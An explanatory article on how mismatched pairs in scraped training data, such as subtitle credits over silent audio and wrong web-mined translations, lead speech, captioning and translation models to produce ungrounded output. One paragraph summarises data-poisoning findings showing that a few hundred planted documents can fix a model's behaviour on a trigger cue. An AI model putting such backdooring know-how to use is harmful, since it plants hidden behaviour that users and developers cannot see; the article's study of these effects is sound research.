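# How mismatched web data teaches models to produce outputs their inputs do not support

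## What are mismatched pairs, and how common are they in scraped data?

Many machine learning models produce text from an input, such as a transcript from a recording, a caption from an image, or a translation from a sentence. They learn from pairs, each made up of an input and the text the model should produce for it. The largest collections of pairs come from the web, where automatic tools gather them by the million and nobody checks most of them. In some pairs, the text does not match the input, and a model that learns from these mismatched pairs can produce text that its input does not support.

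The simplest case is silence paired with text. When users gave a completely silent recording to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, the Arabic transcript was a line meaning "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects this and similar complaints in other languages. The German transcript was a subtitling credit for the public broadcaster ZDF, and Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. One user's explanation, which Healy accepts, is that Whisper learned partly from subtitled web video. Subtitlers often put a credit at the end of their file, where the video has only music, applause or silence. A silent clip should produce no text, but in Zolkepli's (2026) tests in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of silent clips.

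Credits turn up after real speech too. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of the sixteen whole conversations that Whisper transcribed. One transcript ended with "Subtitles by" and a name. In another, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much" to a woman's account of her mother's death. The wording of the credit suggests that it came from subtitle files, but nothing in the sentence about a wife suggests the same. The researchers could find no pattern in when Whisper invented sentences.

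### How a model learns from pairs

A model of this kind writes its output one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the input and the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word. It then picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the text.

During training, the text half of the pair serves as the right answer, or target. The standard training objective is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, write it out for an image *I* and a caption *c*, in a form that comes to this:

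loss = −log p(*c* | *I*) = sum of −log p(next word | words so far, *I*)

The loss is a sum over every word of the caption and the marker that ends it. A word the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. For a silent recording, the correct target is empty, so the end marker is the only term.

Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the total loss over all pairs, which makes the targets more probable given their inputs. No term in the formula depends on whether the caption is true of the image. A wrong caption therefore changes the parameters just as a correct one does, and often more, because text to which the model assigns a low probability has a higher loss. Kang and colleagues point out that captioning models generally rest on the assumption that every pair matches.

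Output is grounded when its content can be derived from the input. Researchers usually call ungrounded output hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides it into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that the input doesn't contain. Suppose a model is translating a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" would be an intrinsic hallucination. "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" would be an extrinsic one, even if Michael was happy and did go with a friend, because the source mentions neither.

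Both are departures from the input, which is the sense of hallucination relevant to mismatched pairs, rather than errors about the world. The survey uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. A summary that adds a sentence about Chinese vaccine trials to an article that never mentions them is unfaithful whether or not the trials took place. A transcript that repeats a speaker's false claim word for word is faithful, even though the claim is false.

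### Three kinds of mismatch

In an unrelated pair, the text has nothing to do with the input. *Clue* (Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), a study of how captions relate to their images, gives the example of a picture of a man walking with the caption "a field of strawberries". Much unrelated text is boilerplate, a stock line attached to many different inputs, such as a translator's credit over closing music.

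A partly unsupported pair is harder to spot because its text describes the input but adds facts that nobody could infer from it. One web photograph in the same study has the caption "approaching our campsite, at 1550m of elevation on the slopes". A photograph can show slopes, but not the altitude or whose campsite lies ahead. The same problem occurs in WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts with biographies, and in XSum, which pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries.

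In the remaining kind of mismatched pair, the text matches a different moment of the recording or covers only part of its content. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) notes that people in instructional videos describe their plans before a demonstration and explain the details afterwards. A caption timed to the speech can therefore be paired with footage of something else. Subtitles often leave out part of what the speaker said, so a model trained on condensed subtitles has targets with missing words. Some targets also contain words that nobody spoke, because the subtitler rephrased the sentence to shorten it.

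Real pairs do not always fit neatly into one category. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited text that automatic tools had collected from the web. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch sentence names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The sentences share a form and a subject, and each may have been true when it was written, but the Dutch is a wrong translation because it names a different person and country. Another pair matches 24 March 2018 with 14 November 2018. The auditors worried that such pairs would encourage models to invent facts in fluent, plausible translations, which readers have little reason to doubt.

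### Why scraping produces them

Building a paired dataset from the web requires a rule for deciding which text goes with which input. These rules use text that people wrote for some other purpose. Ji and colleagues identify such rules of thumb as a main source of divergence between inputs and targets. The other source is the task itself, since in some tasks a good answer goes beyond the input.

The text paired with a scraped image is usually alt text, which website authors add so that screen readers can read it aloud and search engines can index it. A news writer has reason to name the person and the event, even when the picture alone would identify neither. Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with their alt text, draws on news, advertisements, blogs and educational pages whose authors followed their own unpublished guidelines, so the captions differ from site to site.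 Alikhani and colleagues found that captions from the picture agency Getty Images mostly describe what is visible or how and where the photograph was taken, while those from the newspaper *Daily Mail* mostly tell a story around it.

Subtitles have to be short enough to read before the next one appears. They also include text that isn't speech, such as credits and, for deaf viewers, notes about music and sounds. On Swiss German television, the speech is in dialect but the subtitles are in Standard German. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, trained Whisper on such broadcasts and reports that their subtitles condense the phrasing and adapt the tense.

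Differing conventions can raise a model's measured error rate. Akeret's fully retrained model had a word error rate of 25.6%, meaning that the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words was about a quarter of the number of words in the reference transcripts. The rate fell to 13.8% after Akeret discounted valid differences in tense, word order and spelling. The lower figure depends on one researcher's judgement of what counts as valid, and both figures describe the model's output on a test set, so they are only an indirect sign of how loosely subtitles follow speech.

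For translation, software has to find the matching sentences. CCAligned pairs web pages whose addresses differ only in the language code, then matches their sentences using LASER. This model represents sentences from many languages as vectors, with similar meanings close together. WikiMatrix uses LASER to find matching sentences in Wikipedia. But Wikipedia articles on one subject in two languages are often written independently, so the nearest sentence in the other language may only look like a translation. That is probably how the pairs with the right form and the wrong facts arise.

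In narrated video, each subtitle line is paired with the footage that plays while the narrator speaks it. The two are mismatched whenever the narrator talks about something that is not on the screen.

### How common they are

Published mismatch rates depend heavily on what the auditors counted, as the video collection HowTo100M shows. It contains 136 million short clips from 1.22 million YouTube videos, which its builders found by searching for instructions on practical tasks. For *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) inspected 400 random pairs of clip and text by hand, and in 51% of them at least one object or action from the text was visible in the clip. This test is lenient, because a line that mentions a bowl, a grandmother and a holiday in Spain passes even if only the bowl is visible.

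Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, used a stricter definition. They checked each sentence of narration in 80 videos from the collection, ten hours in all. Only 30% of the sentences described something the video showed at any point, and only 15% described something it showed as the narrator spoke. Much of the other 70% was greetings, chat or remarks about flavour. Going by these two studies, 49% or 85% of the pairs in HowTo100M are mismatched. Most of the gap seems to come from the difference in definition, but some may come from the samples, since Han and colleagues used food and entertainment videos and judged whole sentences instead of short subtitle lines.

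*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) compares several collections on an automatic measure of how well the words fit the pictures. Curated image captions fit closely, and the instructional videos in HowTo100M fit moderately. First-person recordings of everyday life, including many hours from a child's point of view, scored close to what random pairing would give. Those recordings were not scraped from the web, so they are included here only to show the low end of the scale.

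Parallel text, which pairs sentences with their supposed translations, has had the broadest audit. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, who labelled a random sample of about 100 lines per language in each collection. A pair counted as a wrong translation if both halves were in the right language but had different meanings. The table shows their results for CCAligned, WikiMatrix and ParaCrawl. ParaCrawl comes from selected websites and concentrates on European languages.

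| | CCAligned | ParaCrawl | WikiMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in the audit | 65 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentence pairs in the audit | 8,037 | 2,214 | 1,997 |
| Correct, every language counting equally | 29.3% | 76.1% | 23.7% |
| Wrong translation, every language counting equally | 29.5% | 19.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong translation, languages weighted by size | 32.3% | 15.3% | 47.1% |
| Wrong language or no language at all, every language counting equally | 40.9% | 4.6% | 7.7% |

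Weighting by size matters because a model trains on far more sentences from languages with a lot of data than from languages with little. Weighting lowers the rate of wrong translations in ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix but raises it slightly in CCAligned, so bad translations in CCAligned are not confined to languages with little data. Javanese and Tagalog each have more than a million sentences there, and the volunteers found 5% of the Javanese sample and 13% of the Tagalog sample correct.

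These estimates are rough, but not so rough that a rate of 47% or 68% could really be negligible. The auditors favoured languages with the least data, which probably makes the equally weighted figures look worse than a random choice of languages would. But they also told the volunteers to forgive translation mistakes as long as the overall meaning came through, which makes the figures look better. Some volunteers did not speak the language they were judging. On a subset of CCAligned, these volunteers chose the same label as proficient speakers 66% of the time, and agreed with them on whether a pair was correct 79% of the time.

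For images, Alikhani and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from Conceptual Captions. Their annotators were two linguistics students whose labels agreed well on a shared subset (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). About 65% of the captions described what was visible and only about 3% were irrelevant to the image. It would be a mistake to read the remaining third as mismatched, or the 65% as clean, because one caption could have several labels. About a quarter of all captions gave information about the making of the photograph. Most of these concerned how someone took it, for instance as a close-up, which a viewer can often see. But the breakdown implies that around 8% of all captions stated a time and 7% a place, and many of those details would be guesses for a model with only the image to go on. (Some would not be: "in the city" counted as a place.)

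In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hand-sorted 500 pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images with alt text. In 3.7% the caption was unrelated to the image, typically because the link to the original picture had broken. In another 20.7% the caption matched only the writing in the image, as with many book covers. Whether those pairs are mismatched depends on the model, since one that reads text in images could derive the caption. But Maini and colleagues wanted a model that learns what things look like, and in their experiments such pairs did as much harm as wrong captions.

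The 3.7% also describes only the pairs that remained after LAION's builders removed those with low CLIP similarity, a score from a model that learned to match images with texts. Before such filtering, the share can be much higher. *MarsRetrieval* (2026) drew 86,182 candidate pairs from two large web collections to build a benchmark for searching images of Mars. Removing duplicate captions left 61,868 pairs, and the team rejected 33,321 of these, or 54%, mainly because text and image did not match well enough. But the team relied on an automatic score to judge the match, and the subject is so specialised that the figure is weak evidence about web images in general.

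Akeret's Swiss German speech corpus is unusual in having a separate count of credits and similar text. The count covers clips from the public broadcaster SRF, where professionals write the subtitles. Akeret's filters removed 57,296 clips, 17.8% of the total. The most common reason was silence in more than half of the clip (26,257 clips), followed by background noise and clips being too short. Credits, music cues and markers for deaf viewers accounted for 2,362 clips, or 4.1% of the rejections and about 0.7% of all clips.

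The true share is probably somewhat higher. The counts for each reason add up exactly to the total, so each clip was given only one reason, and a credit over a silent stretch may have been counted as silence. An earlier step had also removed some text of this kind before the filters ran. The figure leaves out condensed and reworded subtitles, which must be far more common than credits. It also comes from professional subtitles at a single broadcaster, which are likely to be tidier than amateur ones. Even at 0.7%, a corpus of a million clips would contain about 7,000 whose target includes a credit, a music cue or a marker that nobody spoke.

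## Why does a small share of bad pairs change what a model outputs?

Credits, music cues and similar text made up about 0.7% of Akeret's clips. Mismatched pairs are more common for some kinds of input than for others, and a model learns different probabilities for each kind of input it can tell apart. A line that is rare in the data as a whole may therefore be the most common transcript for silent clips. If a model instead added such text to a random 0.7% of its transcripts, the errors would be a minor nuisance.

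### Why the lowest loss includes the noise

For an input *x*, the targets *y* in the training data follow a mixture:

p(*y* | *x*) = (1 − e(*x*)) · g(*y* | *x*) + e(*x*) · q(*y* | *x*)

The mismatch rate e(*x*) is the share of inputs like *x* that have a mismatched target. Grounded targets follow the distribution g, which in translation covers all the acceptable translations of a sentence. Mismatched targets follow q. If the model gives each target the probability m(*y* | *x*), its average log loss on inputs like *x* is:

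average loss = −sum over *y* of p(*y* | *x*) · log m(*y* | *x*)

This is lowest when m equals p, so the best possible loss belongs to a model that reproduces the whole mixture, bad part included.

The individual training steps show why. In the simplest case, the target is either one line of boilerplate, with frequency e, or the one correct text, and the model gives the boilerplate probability m. Each boilerplate pair raises the boilerplate's score by an amount proportional to 1 − m, and each correct pair lowers it by an amount proportional to m. On average, these changes cancel out when e(1 − m) = (1 − e)m, which gives m = e. If m falls below e, training raises it again.

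*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) makes the same argument with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Log loss equals the divergence of the model from the data plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives probability zero to even one target in the data.

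The table shows a case where 1% of the targets are the same line of boilerplate and the other 99% are the correct text.

| Model's probability for the boilerplate | Loss on a boilerplate pair | Loss on a correct pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.138 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.105 | 0.127 |

A user would want the model in the top row, which almost never writes the boilerplate, but its loss is about two and a half times that of the model that matches the data.

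Real datasets show the same pressure on a larger scale. Kang and Hashimoto, who propose dropping the training examples with the highest loss, classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news articles and their titles. Of these headlines, 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would be given, such as the day of the week. Their average loss was 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, so they accounted for nearly half of the total loss. A model can reduce that part of the loss only by giving more probability to facts that its input does not contain. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) report in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that training table-to-text models on log loss almost always leads them to pick up the unsupported content of their targets.

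### Why the average rate misleads

An invented example shows how far e(*x*) can be from the average. Suppose a speech recogniser learns from 2,000,000 clips, of which 1,900,000 contain correctly transcribed speech and 100,000 are silent. Of the silent clips, 90,000 have an empty target and 10,000 have a subtitle credit. Only 0.5% of all the clips are mismatched, but the probability of a credit given silence is 10%. The most likely output for a silent clip is still an empty transcript.

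Now suppose the people preparing the data keep only one in twenty of the empty clips, since these seem to teach the model little. There are still 10,000 credits, but they now make up most of the silent clips. A program that extracts clips only where a subtitle appears would keep no empty clips.

| Empty clips kept | 90,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pairs as a share of all data | 0.50% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
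| Probability of a credit, given silence | 10% | 69% | 100% |
| Probability of no text, given silence | 90% | 31% | 0% |

The overall mismatch rate barely changes, so an audit that reported only this rate would miss the problem. Adding a million clips of clean speech would not lower the 69% or the 100%, because those clips are not silent.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this by varying which questions had "I don't know" as their target. They retrained the language model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. In one version, the target was "I don't know" for questions on which the original model did badly. Another version had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions. The model trained on the first version answered "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar,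 while the model trained on the second showed no such pattern.

In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the correct letters were evenly distributed across familiar training questions, but the target for unfamiliar ones was always B or C. The model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, while its guesses on unfamiliar ones approached an even split between B and C. These experiments concern knowledge of the world rather than faithfulness to an input, but they isolate the relevant variable because the number of "I don't know" targets was the same and only their placement differed.

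A small number of deliberately planted training examples can also change what a model outputs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents, 0.00016% of the training text of the largest model tested, were enough to determine that model's behaviour on inputs containing a particular cue. Adding clean data can strengthen such an effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that mislabelled examples had more influence on inputs sharing their cue when the training data also included correctly labelled examples without that cue.

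### What choosing one token at a time does

Each particular credit can be unlikely even when credits have a combined probability of 69%. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 credits begin with "Subtitles by" and then name one of 30 people, with 200 clips for each name. The other 4,000 begin in many different ways. When 4,500 empty clips remain, each full "Subtitles by" credit has a probability of 1.4%. An empty output has a probability of 31%, which makes it the most likely complete output, more than twenty times as likely as any single credit.

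But models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts by comparing first tokens, not complete outputs. "Subtitles" has a probability of 41%, because all 6,000 credits begin with it, while the end marker, which would leave the output empty, has 31%. Once the model writes "Subtitles", the empty targets no longer affect the output, because none of them begins that way. The model then adds "by" and a name, completing a credit that had a probability of 1.4% at the start.

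Many systems instead use beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at once and compares their total probabilities. In this example, it would find that an empty output is more likely than any credit. But total probability shrinks with every added token, so systems often divide its logarithm by the number of tokens to avoid outputs that are too short. A credit with five tokens, including the end marker, would then score −0.86 and the empty output −1.17, so the system would again output the credit.

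### Why repeated text survives and varied noise mostly does not

Whether a mismatched text *b* becomes the likeliest complete output depends on how concentrated the mismatched and the grounded targets are. It overtakes the best grounded text when:

e(*x*) · q(*b* | *x*) > (1 − e(*x*)) · (highest g for any grounded text)

If the mismatched targets are all different, q is tiny for each, so no single target gets much probability, even though together they may get a lot.

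Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme case in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. Since a random label is right about one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits appeared about 10 times. That small difference was enough for over 90% accuracy on clean test images. When they made the noise favour certain wrong digits, accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any wrong one.

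Text generation differs from this because there may be millions of possible outputs, and probability is split among the correct ones. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) calculates how much this matters. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely correct translations, and the noise consists of ten equally likely bad outputs. A correct translation remains the most likely output as long as less than a third of the data is noise. With the same ten bad outputs, the limit falls to about 8 in 10^30 for a scientific abstract that someone could write in 2^100 equally good ways. Above that limit, even a perfectly trained model gives each bad output a higher probability than any correct one.

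This makes silence an unusual case, because it has only one correct output. Boilerplate would have to be paired with more than half of the silent clips to become the most likely complete text, and with even more if its wording varies. That is why the example above depends so heavily on removing empty clips and on choosing one token at a time. In translation, far less noise is enough to make a wrong output the most likely one, because a sentence has many correct translations.

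*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) compared varied and consistent noise in a German–English translation system. Without noise, the system scored 27.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding shuffled sentence pairs, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data, lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Adding pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the German sentence lowered it by 9.6 points at 5% and 24.0 at 100%. When the copied pairs equalled 20% of the clean data, 60% of the system's outputs were exact copies of the input. Although the copied text differs from pair to pair, this noise is consistent because it follows a single rule, so each input has only one possible copy.

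*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) examined the probabilities behind this kind of failure. The English–French model spread probability thinly across correct translations. Even 10,000 sampled outputs covered only about a quarter of its total probability. Copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in the two datasets. The model's probability of starting a copy matched the rate in the training data, as the mixture predicts. After about three copied tokens, the model continued the copy almost with certainty.

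Choosing one token at a time therefore offers some protection against copies, because a narrow search usually discards a copy at its unlikely first token. A wider search keeps the copy long enough for the near-certain tokens that follow to raise its probability above that of the translations. In a separate test, Ott and colleagues started with data that had no copies and replaced 1% of the targets with copies. This lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points when the search kept 20 partial outputs. At 10%, every search except the one that kept a single partial output lost more than half of its score. Credits over silence follow the opposite pattern, because their shared opening is the most likely choice at the first token and their probability is split among different credits only later.

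Some of the damage comes from how a system chooses its output. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems on data in which about 10% of the targets were copies of the source. With beam search, about 50% of the outputs were copies. With minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many outputs from the same model and picks the one most similar to the others, the share fell below 10%, because a copy has little in common with the sampled translations. They acknowledge that the setting is artificial, since copies are easy to remove from real data.

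Consistent errors can survive even when correct answers are equally common in a model's training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would divide probability equally between the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of that probability, though smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed one false rule per type of problem, the figure was 48.8%. With a different false rule, the model somewhat preferred the correct answers, so consistency alone does not guarantee that an error survives.

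*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) considers the opposite case, text with no pattern. It expresses the loss on mixed data as a weighted average of the losses on clean and noisy text. Taking probability away from clean text barely lowers the loss on random text, so a small enough share of random text leaves the best solution almost unchanged.

### When the input gives the model little to go on

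The argument so far applies only if the training data contain enough inputs like *x* to define a mismatch rate. The data may contain very few examples of silence, static or blurred photographs, in which case the output depends on how the model extrapolates.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found, using eight image and text datasets, that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best answer the model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer matches the overall frequencies of the labels. Unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the network's later layers, so constants in the network, rather than the input, mostly determined the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

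These models predicted labels and numbers rather than text. For a text generator, the equivalent fallback is the language prior, which is what the model would write from its knowledge of text alone. Boilerplate has an advantage here too, because a sign-off may occur thousands of times while an ordinary sentence rarely occurs twice. This makes the sign-off likelier than almost any other complete text.

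A model may lean on the language prior even for ordinary inputs if doing so costs little. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate the cost for models that answer questions about images:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with the image = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer when the question is known. If most answers are easy to guess from the question, a model can ignore the image and still have almost the lowest possible loss. In long texts, the preceding words similarly make the next word easier to guess. For example, after "Thanks for", a speech recogniser can predict "watching" with little help from the audio.

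Ahmed and colleagues also point out that if no training pair has a blank image, the loss is the same whatever the model does with one. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. They assume this in their derivation and do not prove it, but it fits what other researchers have observed. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that they had not provided. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported normal results. Models can fail this way without being trained on mismatched pairs, but such pairs can determine what the models say when they do.

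### What memorisation adds

Large models can also memorise parts of their training data word for word. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorisation rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and more than proportionally with the number of times a passage is repeated. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found a similar rise with size, at rates that vary widely between model families. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built to study memorisation, the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer repetitions to memorise a passage than a smaller one did.

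Memorising a mismatched pair that occurs once may do little harm, because the model can attach the wrong text to that one input. But boilerplate recurs many times in the same words, so it is the sort of text that large models memorise. This probably explains why invented credits name a particular translator or broadcaster. It also means a larger model is not an obvious fix. *Hubble* found that the same repeated passages were harder to memorise in a larger corpus, but extra data would not change the mismatch rate for silence unless it included silent clips.

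Small changes to the input also seem to disrupt a model's translations of memorised sentences. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) put a common word in front of German sentences from their training data. Of the 100 sentences that the model had memorised most, 51 then received a translation with almost nothing in common with the original one, compared with only one of 100 randomly chosen sentences. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they measured memorisation by counting only exact matches of the whole output. A plausible explanation is that the model had linked each complete sentence to its translation without learning which source words supported which words in the translation.

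### Where the argument is idealised

The derivation treats e(*x*) as known, but most inputs in real data occur only once, so the model has to estimate the rate from inputs it represents as similar. It may group silence with quiet speech or music. With limited data, even varied noise can reduce accuracy. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

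Real models also don't fit the mixture exactly. Krestnikov trained the same models on data without any false rule and scored 18 possible answers per problem. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, while the model with 86 million parameters gave them 0.3%. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate a poor fit more simply, with a single bell curve that has to cover a large cluster of good data and a small cluster of bad data. Log loss is lowest when the curve's peak lies between the clusters, where there is hardly any data. A model that is too simple for the mixture can therefore produce outputs that resemble neither the grounded targets nor the mismatched ones.

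Some systems sample the next token at random according to its probability instead of taking the most likely one. In the silent-clip example with all 90,000 empty targets, always taking the most likely token produces no credits, while sampling produces them for about one in ten silent clips. With 4,500 empty targets, sampling produces credits 69% of the time, and taking the most likely token produces them every time. When the noise is varied, sampling can do worse than taking the most likely output. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. The most likely story has no mistakes, but a sampled one has ten on average.

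## What happens when mismatched pairs are added or removed on purpose?

If mismatched pairs cause ungrounded output, adding them to a clean dataset should produce it, and removing them from a noisy one should reduce it. Researchers have tried both. In the most detailed experiment on adding them, Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, so that roughly 12% of the combined data was mismatched. They made four versions of this dataset, which differed in whether the added source sentences, the added targets, both or neither came from a small, repeated set, and trained a separate model on each.

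### Repeated and varied noise in translation

Each small set contained 21 sentences, each repeated 1,000 times. Raunak and colleagues then gave every model the same 21 source sentences and checked the translations by hand. Only the models trained on noise with repeated sources had seen these sentences before.

| Added pairs | Output for the 21 sentences, German to English | Output for the 21 sentences, English to German | Ordinary test score (BLEU), German to English |
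|---|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Varied sources, varied targets | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| Varied sources, repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied targets | 2 hallucinations, both copied targets | 33.26 |
| Repeated sources, varied targets | 16 looping outputs | 10 looping outputs | 34.03 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | The wrong target every time | The wrong target every time | 33.89 |

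With repeated targets and varied sources, 43% of the German-to-English outputs were hallucinations, and 38% copied a training target word for word. The model translated one German sentence, which means roughly "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future", as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

With repeated sources and varied targets, 76% of the outputs repeated phrases in a loop. The translation of the same sentence began with the US, which "has been in the past two decades", and went on to the world, which "has been in the past". The training data had paired this sentence with 1,000 different targets, none of them likely. The model probably relied on its language prior instead, producing words that often follow one another in English. When both sources and targets were repeated, the model had only one target to learn for each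 source and reproduced it perfectly.

The ordinary test score moved by at most 0.4 points in either translation direction, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the hallucinations. This is probably because the ordinary test set comes from the same collection as the clean pairs, while the 21 sentences come from the same collection as the added pairs. Nearly all the training targets were right for sentences like those in the ordinary test and wrong for sentences like the 21. The experiment shows the effect of a high mismatch rate on one kind of input, but not what the same 21,000 pairs would do if their sources resembled the clean data. The change of collection cannot explain the hallucinations by itself, because the model without added pairs produced none on the same sentences.

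With only 21 sentences, nine hallucinations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 63%, and the rate for English to German was only 10%. Raunak and colleagues also trained just one model for each pattern and direction. The experiment is much better evidence about which kind of noise leads to which kind of error than about how often the errors occur.

Subtitle credits pair varied inputs with repeated targets, since the same line can accompany the closing music of thousands of different videos. It is reasonable to infer that they have the same effect. Consistent with this, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Whisper often outputs stock subtitle-style phrases for recordings without speech. But completely silent clips are almost identical, so a credit over silence may be closer to a pair whose input and target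 are both repeated, which a model memorises.

### The same patterns in speech recognition

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried the same four patterns on audiobook recordings. They added about 10,000 mismatched pairs to 104,000 correct ones and measured the average word error rate across four test sets. It was 11.4% without the added pairs, 12.2% with repeated recordings and varied transcripts, 13.9% when neither recordings nor transcripts were repeated, and 15.4% when both were. With repeated transcripts and varied recordings, it reached 27.4%. Most of that model's errors were copies of the repeated transcripts. Hallucinations made up 8% of its output, compared with 1% to 2% for the other models.

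This time the ordinary test score got worse. The mismatched recordings were apparently audiobooks too, so the model could not tell them apart from the recordings with correct transcripts. Correct transcripts were far more common, but a recording that is hard to make out has many possible transcripts. As in translation, a repeated transcript then needs only a small share of the probability to be the most likely one. The results are compatible with this explanation, as the error rate rose to about 39% on the two harder test sets and stayed below 17% on the two easier ones.

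Raunak and colleagues found loops with repeated sources and varied targets, but in Frieske and Shi's experiment, loops came mainly from pairs with both sides repeated. When Frieske and Shi put a second of random noise in front of the test recordings, the model trained on varied noise hallucinated more often, and most of what it wrote was not copied from the training data.

### Memorised pairs

Raunak and colleagues found that putting a common word in front of a memorised sentence often changed its translation completely. They added no noise to the data in this experiment. To find memorised sentences, they trained ten models on random subsets of the data. A pair's memorisation score was how much more closely the output matched the target in models trained on the pair than in models that were not. They then tried 30 different words in front of each sentence, and the 100 most memorised sentences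 produced 431 hallucinations in up to 3,000 attempts.

The most memorised pairs tended to be odd rather than wrong, such as a line of "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" and a piece of arithmetic. One pair that the model had barely memorised matched a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" with "it looks like the technological problem is solved", so the supposedly clean data contained at least one unrelated pair. One example is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if an unrelated pair does less harm when it occurs only once.

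### When a noisy model writes training data

Developers often train one model on the output of another, which gives hallucinations a way to spread. In a method called distillation, an existing model translates the source sentences, and a new model learns from these translations instead of the original targets. Raunak and colleagues used their models to retranslate the 160,000 German sentences. There were too many translations to check by hand, so they used an automatic rule. It selected the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their source, then flagged any that looped or that the model had also given for a different source.

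The rule flagged 41 pairs in the original data, 120 in the output of the model trained without added noise, and 688 in the output of the model trained on repeated targets. For the other three models trained with added noise, it flagged between 119 and 136. The number of flagged pairs therefore grows even without added noise, but only repeated targets increased it much further. The 688 pairs are only 0.4% of the data, but the rule could flag at most 1%.

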